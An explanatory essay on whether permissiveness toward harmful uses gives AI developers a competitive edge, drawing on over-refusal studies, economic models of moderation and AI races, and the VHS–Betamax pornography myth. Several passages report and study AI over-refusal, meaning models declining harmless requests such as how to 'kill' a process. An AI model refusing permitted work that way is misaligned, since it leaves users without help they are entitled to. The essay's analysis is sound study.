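# Could permissiveness toward harmful uses become a competitive advantage among AI developers?

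## What permissiveness and competitive advantage mean here

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, limit what people can do with them. Permissiveness is how much a developer allows its system to do or be used for. Some developers are more permissive than others, and a common worry is that customers will prefer products that refuse less, so permissive developers will earn more and careful ones will have to relax their rules or lose business. Here, a developer has a competitive advantage if it gains customers or profit relative to its rivals and the gain outlasts the first burst of attention.

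Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, is betting that permissiveness is a competitive advantage. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, without many of the usual safeguards. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and alter it. Abliteration's intended customers seem to be programmers who find larger firms' safeguards too easily triggered.

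If Abliteration grew quickly, it would be hard to say why, because customers buy the service that runs the model as well as the model itself. The company says its model keeps everything from GLM-5.3 except the refusals, but even if that is true, customers could be choosing it for the service rather than the permissiveness. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares companies that host identical open-weight models and reports differences in price, speed, reliability and even answer quality. One host's copy could score nearly normally on a knowledge test but fail badly at multi-step reasoning. Over 43 days, the cheapest acceptable host kept changing, although prices rarely moved.

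Products from different developers differ far more than that. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected prices for 318 models and found that those that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not. In the cheapest tier, prices halved about every 13 months. Du also found that the market had become much less concentrated. The standard concentration index, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has all the sales, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. Smaller developers as a group were therefore taking share from the leaders, and a permissive one that grew in those years may have grown with the rest rather than because it was permissive.

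A single customer can also have several reasons for switching developers. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, describes thinking about leaving Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for Google's Gemini. Grush found Gemini better value for money but Claude better at remembering long conversations. Then, in Grush's experience, newer versions of Claude began to mistake innocent questions for sinister ones. If Grush leaves, the figures will show one lost subscriber, and nobody could tell from them whether the price or the misreadings caused it.

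### Four meanings of "fewer restrictions"

A refusal is a response in which the system declines all or part of a request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses on a five-point scale: a direct answer, hedged or partial help, a plain "can't", a refusal that dwells on policy, and a response that blocks even safe, related requests or ends the conversation. Two studies can report different refusal rates for the same product merely because they start counting responses as refusals at different points on such a scale.

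**Less over-refusal.** Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a player who asks how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty* and is refused because of the word "kill". *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives a similar example of programmers who ask how to "kill" a running process. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models intended for criminal-law work refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused benign requests touching on cybersecurity and biology, Wright reported.

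A developer can reduce over-refusal without giving more help to people who mean harm. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports on two training methods that protected a model about equally well against harmful requests. Before training, the model refused 53% of 1,000 harmless prompts that merely look alarming. It refused 66% after training with one method and 99% after training with the other. The prompts were chosen because models tend to wrongly refuse them, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But the gap between the methods shows that a product can be much less irritating and about as safe.

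One form of permissiveness is allowing **lawful adult content**, which is legal for adults but offensive to some people. Written erotica is the plainest example. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in its *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version barred erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts, but added that the company was exploring a way to allow it for adults. A developer can also permit only some kinds of adult content. The "adult mode" OpenAI later planned would have produced explicit text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI then shelved the plan, and in September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still gave no launch date.

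**Help with acts that injure others.** A sexual image of a real person made without their consent harms that person, whatever the maker intended. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made and shared many such images around the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Spec* considers erotica for adults but, in the same passage, draws a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

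A developer can also loosen its contractual limits on what customers may do with a model, without changing the model. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves wide room for military use.

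Evidence about one of these four does not carry over to the others, because the buyers and the risks differ. A programmer who wants an answer about a running process has little in common with someone who wants to humiliate a classmate, or with a defence ministry. Fixing pointless refusals exposes a developer to almost no legal risk, whereas offering tools for making sexual images of real people can lead to action by prosecutors and app stores. A survey in which users say they hate needless refusals is therefore not evidence about whether a developer would profit from permitting deepfakes. Similarly, the often-repeated story that pornography decided the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats would, if true, be evidence only about lawful films.

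A harmful use is one that injures the user or someone else. Non-consensual images plainly qualify, and some government contracts may, depending on what the customer does. Requests refused through over-refusal are harmless by definition. Erotica for adults is generally not harmful either, although it can be when it reaches children. Cybersecurity uses are harder to classify because Abliteration offers its model both for attacking computer systems and for testing their defences, and the technical help can be identical.

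### How developers impose restrictions

Developers first train a model to answer some requests and decline others, often using a written description of the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither business customers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI has a hard rule against helping someone build a bomb, but its rule against insulting people is a default, so a user who asks for a mocking speech about himself should normally get one.

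Developers place filters around the model. These are separate programs that screen what a user sends in or what the system is about to send back. Usage policies tell people what they may not do with the product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit non-consensual intimate content, among other things, and people who break the rules can lose access. OpenAI also grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions, each tied to a particular use and its conditions. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the usage policies part of its contract with business customers.

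Age checks let a developer run one product under two sets of rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) interpreted the launch as an admission that OpenAI could protect adults better and chooses not to. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* put the error rate of ChatGPT's age prediction above 10%, which would be serious for any product that relied on it to keep erotica from children.

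These layers do not always match. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* describes, partly because training lags behind changes to the text. Users notice the mismatch, and one started a thread on the company's forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. Ranking developers by their published policies may therefore produce a different order than ranking them by how their products behave.

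### Network effects, switching costs and gatekeepers

Whether a gain in customers lasts depends partly on what keeps them from switching. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A product has a direct network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as other people adopt it, as with telephones. An indirect network effect works through a related market. For example, when more people own one kind of computer, firms write more software for it, which makes the computer more valuable to all its owners. Markets with network effects can tip toward whichever product people expect to win. Compatibility weakens the effect, because customers can get the same benefits without staying with the largest supplier.

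Chatbots may not have strong network effects. One person's chatbot does not become much more useful when a neighbour has the same one. Indirect effects are more plausible, for instance where outside programmers build tools around one company's model, but they would be weak wherever the tools work with any model.

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival. Klemperer's examples include closing a bank account and learning new software. Chatbot users often stand to lose their accumulated history, which is roughly what kept Grush with Claude. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how firms use introductory offers and low opening prices to win customers before switching costs bind them. Loose rules could serve the same purpose if enough customers cared about them and then found it hard to leave.

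A gatekeeper is a firm that controls a developer's access to customers or money, such as an app store or a payment network. Apple has long banned pornography from its App Store. Its notice to app makers *Siri AI is now open to all developers* (autumn 2026) added an explicit duty to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images. Apps with virtual companions that engage users in romantic or sexual content now receive a minimum age rating of 18. Gatekeepers can come under pressure themselves. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove Grok from their stores, according to Senator Wyden's office. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) summarises a letter to senators, obtained by NBC News, in which Apple said it had privately threatened to remove Grok in January 2026.

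### A chain of four steps

The claim that permissiveness gives a developer a competitive advantage combines four claims: users want fewer restrictions, they switch products to get them, the developer's gain is lasting and profitable, and rivals loosen their own restrictions in response. Each can be true while the next is false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

*Users want permissiveness.* The relevant evidence includes surveys, complaints and experiments in which people choose between two answers. OpenAI wrote in the *Model Spec* that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", and Fortune (2025) reported the view that the company announced its plans for erotica partly to show these users that it was listening. Such requests show that some people want the change, but not how many. The claim would be wrong if typical users, shown looser and stricter answers without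 knowing which was which, had no preference or preferred the stricter ones.

*Users move.* The evidence for this step has to be behaviour, such as cancelled subscriptions, new accounts and spending that shifts from one supplier to another, because people may not act on what they say they want. The best test would be for a developer to loosen its rules for a random half of its users and change nothing else. Developers can run such tests, but outsiders seldom see the results. The next best test is to track the use of rival products over the weeks of a dated rule change that did not coincide with a new model or price. If users who run into refusals complain but stay at the same rate as everyone else, this step fails, however strongly they want looser rules.

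Permissiveness gives a developer a competitive advantage only if the customers it attracts stay and bring in more money than the looser rules cost. Download charts are weak evidence of this because they reflect a few days of curiosity. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, as Axios noted, but that is no better evidence for strictness than a similar surge for a looser product would be for permissiveness. Better evidence would be how many of the new customers remain after several months and how much they spend, minus the costs of lawsuits, fines, removal by a gatekeeper and the loss of business customers who do not want the association.

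*Rivals follow.* This claim is that other developers later loosen the same kind of restriction in response to the competitor. Timing alone can't show why they did it, because several companies may be reacting to the same complaints or the same change of government, or may have found a way to cut needless refusals. Internal documents or executives' explanations would be stronger evidence. Rivals that kept their rules while losing customers would be evidence against the claim.

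This last step can happen without the others. OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models wide latitude to set their own rules, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI is describing those businesses, not AI developers, and it says it trusts this to be true without giving figures. But an executive at an AI developer who believed the same about their own market might loosen the company's rules before it had lost any customers. That belief, even if wrong, can start a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safeguards because it expects the others to.

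## What economic models predict

Economists have studied how strictly a social media platform should moderate its users' posts and how quickly rival AI developers will release risky technology. Both problems are close to this one, but neither is about what a chatbot refuses, so only some of the reasoning applies to permissiveness.

### How strict should a single firm be?

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a profit-seeking social media platform with no rivals. The platform's potential users range from 0 to 1 in how extreme their posts are. Users enjoy posting, and the more extreme ones enjoy it more. They also enjoy reading, but they dislike every post more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cut-off and removes every post above it. The people who wrote those posts leave, but the site becomes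 more pleasant for milder users, and some of them join.

An ad-funded platform in this model earns the same amount from each user, so it wants as many users as possible. In one example from Liu and colleagues, reading is worth at most 0.25 to a user and posting is worth between 0 and 0.2. With those values, an ad-funded platform that removed nothing would attract only the most extreme 47% of potential users. If it removed the most extreme 29% of posts, it would lose the users who wrote them but attract the other 71%.

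At that cut-off, the mildest users find the site only just worth visiting for free, so any fee would drive them away. To charge them, a subscription platform has to make the site more pleasant, so it removes the most extreme 59% of posts. It keeps 41% of potential users, each paying about 0.17.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless expect subscription platforms to moderate in fewer circumstances than ad-funded ones, though more strictly when they do. If extreme users get enough out of posting, a subscription platform earns more by charging them a high fee and leaving their posts up, since the fee already keeps out the milder people who would mind. As a rough check, the researchers paid people to grade the written content policies of 103 real platforms. Only two platforms did not moderate, and both relied on subscriptions. The ad-funded platforms tended to have looser policies. This fits the theory,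 but written policies can differ a good deal from what a platform removes.

These results depend on users being annoyed by other users' content, but users of a private chatbot do not read each other's conversations. If one customer asks for erotica, another who dislikes it never sees it. Without that annoyance, the platform in the model would remove nothing, because removing content would lose users and attract none. An image generator attached to a social network is closer to the platform in the model, since other people see the pictures.

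For most chatbots, then, the commercial reasons for strictness must come from something other than users' dislike of each other's content. They may come from advertisers. Liu and colleagues contrast their work with a 2020 model by Madio and Quinn, in which a platform moderates to please advertisers who object to some content. Business customers, courts and gatekeepers could give an AI developer similar reasons to be strict.

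One result about filters probably does carry over to AI developers. In the model, a subscription platform always gains from a more accurate filter. An ad-funded platform may prefer an inaccurate one even when accuracy costs nothing, because the filter's mistakes let some extreme users stay. A developer that charges for its chatbot has a similar reason to reduce over-refusal, because customers get less for their money when the chatbot refuses harmless questions.

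### Who pays the developer

A developer's mix of customers can determine whether loosening its content rules is profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 30 from consumers and 70 from businesses. Looser rules would raise its consumer revenue by 15%, or 4.5, and lower its business revenue by 5%, or 3.5. They would also add 2 in expected liability (the cost of lawsuits and fines multiplied by their probability), leaving the developer 1 worse off.

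If consumers instead pay 70 and businesses 30, the same policy brings in 10.5 more from consumers, loses 1.5 from businesses and adds the same 2 in liability, for a net gain of 7. The policy breaks even for a developer that earns 35 of every 100 from consumers, so two companies with different revenue mixes could make opposite decisions even if they agree about what users want.

The gain of 7 could easily disappear. If two-thirds of the extra consumer revenue is lost after a few months, the increase is 5% rather than 15%, and the developer only breaks even. The liability figure matters as much. If the expected cost of 2 reflects a 2% chance of losing 100, a 9% chance would also eliminate the gain. A startup with few assets has less to lose in court than a large company, so it might reasonably take a risk that the larger one would not.

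Adding a rival changes the result again. If two developers each earn 70 from consumers and 30 from businesses, and any customer who leaves one goes to the other, a developer that loosens its rules alone gains 7. The other loses 10.5 in consumer revenue and gains 1.5 from businesses, so it is 9 worse off. If both loosen their rules, no customer has a reason to switch, and the only change is that each developer pays 2 more in liability.

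Each developer does better by loosening its limits on harmful uses, whatever the other does. If its rival stays strict, a developer gains 7 by loosening and nothing by staying strict. If its rival loosens, it loses 2 by loosening too and 9 by staying strict. Both therefore loosen in a race to the bottom that leaves each 2 worse off than when they started and gives neither a competitive advantage.

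But if both developers earn 30 from consumers and 70 from businesses, each does better by staying strict, whatever the other does. A developer that loosens alone loses 1. If its rival loosens, it loses 1 by staying strict and 2 by following. Whether careful developers will have to relax their rules therefore depends heavily on who their customers are and how many of them would switch.

### How a small lead can become a large one

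In the race between consumer-funded developers, the first to loosen its restrictions loses its gain as soon as the other copies it. Indirect network effects can change this outcome by letting the early gain grow before the rival reacts.

When two brands of video recorder, A and B, are incompatible, shops stock more tapes for the more common brand, and new buyers prefer the brand with more tapes. Suppose, as another invented example, that when A outsells B by some ratio in one round of sales, it outsells B by the square of that ratio in the next. If A starts with 55% of sales, its share rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over the next four rounds. In the round after that it exceeds 99%, and the market has tipped.

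The reason for A's initial lead may matter only in the first round. A might have allowed a kind of tape that B did not, and B could copy that policy in the third round and still not recover. People who credit pornography with VHS's victory over Betamax have something like this in mind.

But tipping requires strong feedback. If each round's ratio were the square root of the last one rather than its square, A's share would fall from 55% to 52.5% and then to about 51%, and its lead would fade. Owners of the more popular machine would still find more tapes, but other reasons for choosing a machine would outweigh this network effect. Feedback also weakens if people can easily own both machines, or if one machine plays both kinds of tape.

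### Which of these forces chatbots have

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early leader in AI could keep its lead. One is **data feedback**. People's prompts, corrections and habits help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more people. The paper cites the Portuguese competition authority, which emphasises unusual requests because developers find these hard to anticipate. It also cites research by Hagiu and Wright, who found that data feedback is weaker when rivals can get similar data, or when a model soon learns most of what the data can teach it.

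A permissive developer would collect data that stricter rivals do not have. Records of romantic role-play, for instance, might help its model write better romantic role-play, but they would less obviously improve its programming or its answers about tax. The data might therefore secure a niche without much improving the developer's position in the wider market.

Choi and colleagues also describe a feedback loop inside AI companies. A developer with better models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster. This could be a powerful advantage, but it does not depend on what the public is allowed to do with the product. Permissiveness would contribute only by bringing in money for research.

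**Stored memory** is a switching cost, and Choi and colleagues expect it to grow as AI agents become part of people's work. But one user's stored history has no value to another, so memory does little to attract new customers and can preserve a lead but is unlikely to enlarge it. It also protects strict incumbents from permissive newcomers, since the incumbents' existing users have the most to lose by leaving.

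Developer tools that work with only one company's model are the closest thing chatbots have to video tapes, which played only on machines of the matching format. Permissiveness could matter indirectly, because a programmer building a romance app needs a model that will write romance and might build everything else around the same model.

**Using several chatbots at once** is easy, partly because many have free versions. Someone whose chatbot refuses a request can try another within a minute and then return to the first, so the permissive product gets that request but may not gain a subscriber. Switching was harder with video recorders, which were a large purchase that committed the owner to one format.

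Du measured a fall in market concentration, the opposite of what strong network effects would produce, so the market does not appear to be tipping. That could change if agents become much harder to replace. For now, chatbots look closer to the example in which a lead fades, and a developer that gained customers through loose rules would probably have to keep competing for them on price and quality.

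### A model of rushing to release

Choi and colleagues built a model around the advantage of going first. It has two identical firms and two periods. Each firm has an AI technology that may turn out to be unsafe, and can release it in the first period or wait.

A safe technology earns 1 per period if only one firm is selling. If both are, they split the market. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released. Its owner then withdraws the product and pays for part of the damage, while society bears the rest.

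A firm that waits spends the first period beta testing its product before public release. The test never flags a safe technology as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. The waiting firm can also learn from what happens to its rival. AI companies use similar methods, so if one firm's technology is unsafe, the other's probably is too.

Finally, the first mover has an advantage. If only one firm releases early and its technology proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters.

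Choi and colleagues focus on risks high enough that an early release loses money on average in the first period. With lower risks, both firms would release immediately even if they coordinated to maximise joint profit, so competition would not affect their decision.

In the simplest case, testing is perfect, so a firm loses no information by waiting. Two coordinating firms would both wait, but competing firms might not, because each weighs the expected loss from an early release against the value of a head start. That value is the probability that both technologies are safe multiplied by the market share above one half that the first mover would keep.

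Suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe and the correlation between the risks is 0.5. An unsafe release costs its owner 1, both periods count equally, and a first mover keeps 70% of the market. These values illustrate the formulas and do not estimate any real risk. A firm that releases alone has a 45% chance of earning 1 in the first period and a 55% chance of losing 1, so it expects to lose 0.10. The chance that both technologies are safe is about 33%, which makes the extra 20 points of market share worth about 0.065. The table gives one firm's expected profit over the two periods.

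| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.287 | 0.222 |
| **Firm releases early** | 0.252 | 0.237 |

Each firm does better by matching its rival, whether the rival waits or releases early. Both firms waiting and both firms releasing early are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its decision alone.

A firm loses less by rushing when the other does too, because the two split the market and therefore the expected first-period loss, so each loses 0.05 instead of 0.10. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both rush a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Each firm earns 0.237 instead of the 0.287 it could have earned, and rushes only because it expects the other to.

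Whether firms rush only out of fear that a rival will rush depends on how much of the market the first mover would keep. In this example, whatever its rival does, a firm does better by rushing if the first mover would keep 90% of the market and by waiting if it would keep only 60%. The firm's expectations about its rival affect its best choice only when that share is between about 65% and 81%.

With imperfect tests, firms can also make the opposite mistake of waiting too long. Each may hold back to learn from the other's release, even though both would profit from releasing early and learning whether the technology is safe. In Choi and colleagues' model, if a first mover keeps 70% of the market, competition can cause a race to the bottom when the chance that the technology is unsafe is between 50% and about 58%. Between 58% and 73%, competition can cause too few early releases. Above 73%,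 both firms wait, as they would if they were coordinating.

Within the first two regimes, the outcome also depends on how accurate the tests are and how closely the risks are correlated. Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between regimes by assuming that firms with two possible equilibria would settle on the one that is better for both. Allowing for fear of missing out makes races possible in many more cases.

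### What carries over to content rules

The model is about when to deploy a technology that might cause a catastrophe. It doesn't include rules about content. Its firms choose between releasing now and later, whereas an AI developer can tighten or loosen its restrictions many times. Still, three parts of the reasoning seem useful.

Firms race only when a head start is valuable. A rival may need only weeks to copy a looser content rule, and chatbots do not seem to have strong network effects, so the head start from permissiveness is probably small.

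Expectations can also be enough to start a race. In the earlier example with two revenue mixes, each developer had a best choice regardless of what its rival did. Choi and colleagues show that the best choice can instead depend on the rival's. Two developers that would both rather keep their restrictions could drop them because each believed the other was about to. An outsider who saw only the result might conclude that permissiveness had been profitable.

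Developers also have a reason to let a competitor go first. They face many of the same laws and depend on the same app stores, so they can learn from one company's experience with adult content. When Apple's private threat to remove Grok from its store became public, every other developer got some idea of what to expect without risking removal itself.

The biggest difference is that firms in the model don't know whether their technology is dangerous. Developers can know without testing that sexual images of real people, made without their consent, injure those people, though they may not know how customers, courts and gatekeepers will respond. In the model, firms always withdraw an unsafe product because a catastrophe is expensive for them, but a permissive chatbot could injure people for years and remain profitable.

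### More rivals, and more information

Choi and colleagues consider only two firms, but an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), allows any number. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

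The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team is equally happy for a rival to succeed, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level, s, slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

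Under this formula, when µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. A higher µ also reduces risk, because natural differences in capability then decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

More surprisingly, teams are more likely to cause a disaster when they know more about capabilities. With µ and e again at 1, the chance of disaster for two teams rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's. For five teams it rises from 80% to 83%. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close.

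Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and, with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. When enmity is low, sharing information can be safer than keeping it private. With two teams, µ at 1 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. It is still zero if neither team knows even its own capability.

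The main criticism of this model, made by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Racing to Ruin*, is that each team chooses only once, so the teams cannot watch each other and respond. In their own model, two firms each keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race can go, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will follow. If each firm finds out only after a long enough delay, both may race forever.

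The two models are about different information, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms see what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first when they only partly trust each other to behave rationally.

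Content rules are easier to observe than secret research, because a rival can test a public chatbot the day its rules change. This makes a lasting head start less likely and would help developers that wanted to hold back together. It also means a strict developer will quickly notice when a competitor loosens its rules.

The effect of adding competitors has held up better. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each AI lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the total danger from a given research effort does not grow with the number of labs. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. But the labs in Gan's model do not compete for revenue from customers,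 so the model cannot show whether a lab would gain by refusing fewer customer requests.

Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all assume that a disaster ruins every competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sometimes hold back for that reason, because each wants to protect its future profits and the other's recklessness would destroy them. Most harmful uses of a chatbot are closer to Choi and colleagues' model, in which an unsafe release hurts the firm responsible and can leave a safe rival with the whole market. When someone makes a sexual image of a classmate, the classmate suffers, the developer may face a lawsuit, and rival developers lose nothing unless the public blames the whole industry. A careful developer may even gain some business customers. Rivals therefore have less reason to restrain each other over content than over catastrophic risk, and Fudenberg and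 Koh's more hopeful results should not be taken as predictions about content rules.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which the risk likewise falls on the competitor who takes it. The experiment linked unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the findings are tentative. If they hold for companies, developers that are already behind are the most likely to loosen their rules.

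## Did pornography decide the video format wars?

In the late 1970s, anyone who wanted to record television at home had to choose between two incompatible kinds of video cassette recorder. Sony's Betamax, or Beta, went on sale in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in 1976. By 1988, VHS accounted for more than 99% of the machines made in the two formats.

A popular explanation for VHS's win over Betamax is that Sony kept pornography off Betamax while JVC allowed it on VHS, so people who wanted to watch it bought VHS. If so, Sony lost a huge market because of a content rule. Axios stated this as fact in a March 2026 article about AI companies' retreat from adult content, writing that VHS won "in part because Sony's Betamax restricted the recording of adult content". Taken literally, that is impossible, because a video recorder records whatever signal it receives.

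People have long said that pornography decided the video format wars. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, found the claim in a 2006 *Macworld* interview and a 2014 Thrillist article. Academics have repeated it too. Bakker and Taalas (2007), in *The Irresistible Rise of Porn*, note that reliable documentation is hard to find, but they cite six earlier works and write that Sony's policy prevented adult content from developing on Betamax.

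The story combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that adult tapes helped sell early video recorders, whatever their format. The other is that adult tapes tipped the market from Beta to VHS.

### Did adult tapes help sell early recorders?

In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (Coopersmith, 2000), the historian Jonathan Coopersmith describes a common pattern in video recorders, camcorders, the internet and Minitel, a French online service that predated the web. Each was expensive at first, and pornography gave some people a reason to pay, partly because the new technology offered them more privacy and easier access to it. As prices fell and other uses grew, pornography's share of the market shrank, though sales did not necessarily fall.

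Home movies offer a precedent. After the Second World War, camera shops quietly rented out pornographic 8mm films. According to American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025), which summarises another of Coopersmith's papers, a US government report on obscenity described these films as a catalyst for renting or buying projectors, screens and cameras.

For video, the most cited figure is that adult films made up more than half of recorded tapes sold in the first few years. American Heritage attributes it to Coopersmith and adds that adult tapes reached shops in 1977, a year before Hollywood's, and that their share had fallen below 25% by the mid-1980s. The magazine doesn't say who counted the tapes or how.

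The figure has also grown with repetition. Hall notes that by 2014, Thrillist had turned it into more than half of *all* videotape sales. That can't be right, at least for 1979. According to industry figures in Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*, American dealers bought 10 million blank cassettes that year and only 2.6 million prerecorded ones. Even if every prerecorded tape had been pornographic, adult films would have made up about a fifth of the total, and if half had been, about a tenth.

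The adult industry's head start over Hollywood also seems to have been short. The entrepreneur Andre Blay bought the rights to copy mainstream films and sold the tapes by mail for about $50 each. He had sold 40,000 by March 1978 and shipped over 200,000 more by the end of that year, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

Better figures exist for the following decade. Waterman puts adult films at 14% of the wholesale volume of prerecorded tapes in 1983, compared with 67% for films previously shown in cinemas. In April 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Beta Losing Ground to VHS in Battle of Formats* gave the same 14% share for sales in 1984, worth about $100 million, and estimated that adult films made up 25% of rentals. These numbers come from a trade newsletter, an investment firm and unnamed industry reports, and the two 14% figures may not be independent. Still, they suggest adult films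 were a substantial minority of the market by then.

The figures are at least consistent with Coopersmith's pattern. Half of the 2.6 million prerecorded tapes in 1979 would be 1.3 million adult tapes. In 1983, dealers bought 9.5 million prerecorded tapes, and 14% of those is also about 1.3 million. If both shares are roughly right and refer to the number of tapes rather than money, sales of adult tapes hardly changed while sales of other prerecorded tapes grew sixfold.

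Most people bought video recorders to record programmes and watch them later, so pornography's large share of prerecorded tapes does not mean it was a major reason for buying a machine. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), a detailed history of the contest, cites trade reports that three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no prerecorded tapes. In 1983, 40% of owners still never used them, and only 8% called them important. Survey respondents may have understated their interest in pornography, but sales of blank tapes also suggest that recording was the main use.

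In *The Erotic Engine*, the journalist Patchen Barss argues that pornography's customers kept both video recorder manufacturers and local rental shops in business in the early years by paying high prices for machines and tapes. Digital Trends, in *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, quotes Barss asking how the industry survived in 1979, when fewer than 1% of American households owned a recorder.

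That may be true of the shops, which needed something to stock while Hollywood studios held back for fear of piracy, but it is harder to believe of the manufacturers. Cusumano and colleagues report that Japanese companies made about 1.5 million home recorders in 1978 and 2.2 million in 1979, and could not keep up with the growth in early demand. Most manufacturers were also large electronics companies with other products to sell. Adult tapes probably persuaded some people to buy a recorder early, but there is little evidence that the industry would have failed without them.

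### Could Betamax owners watch pornography?

Adult tapes could have given VHS an advantage only if they were scarcer, more expensive or worse on Betamax. Adult films were certainly available on Betamax. Digital Trends reports Barss's finding that there were plenty, because Sony's policy covered only material that the company produced itself. An adult-industry source quoted by Computerwoche, a German technology publication, also recalled companies releasing films on both formats.

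Hall notes that Sony was on record as refusing to let people make adult films on its equipment, and suspects that this referred to its tape-copying service. Film companies usually sent a master tape to a duplication firm, which made hundreds or thousands of copies. An adult studio that Sony turned away could take its master to an independent firm and still release the film on Betamax. Hall's explanation of how the myth began is a guess, but the main objection to the myth does not depend on it, because Sony sold a recording format and had no power over what other companies put on the tapes.

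A weaker version of the story could be true despite this objection. Using other duplicators might have raised costs or delayed releases, leaving Beta with fewer adult titles than VHS. A count of titles on each format between 1977 and 1979, with their prices, would help settle the matter, but the accounts that repeat the story don't give one.

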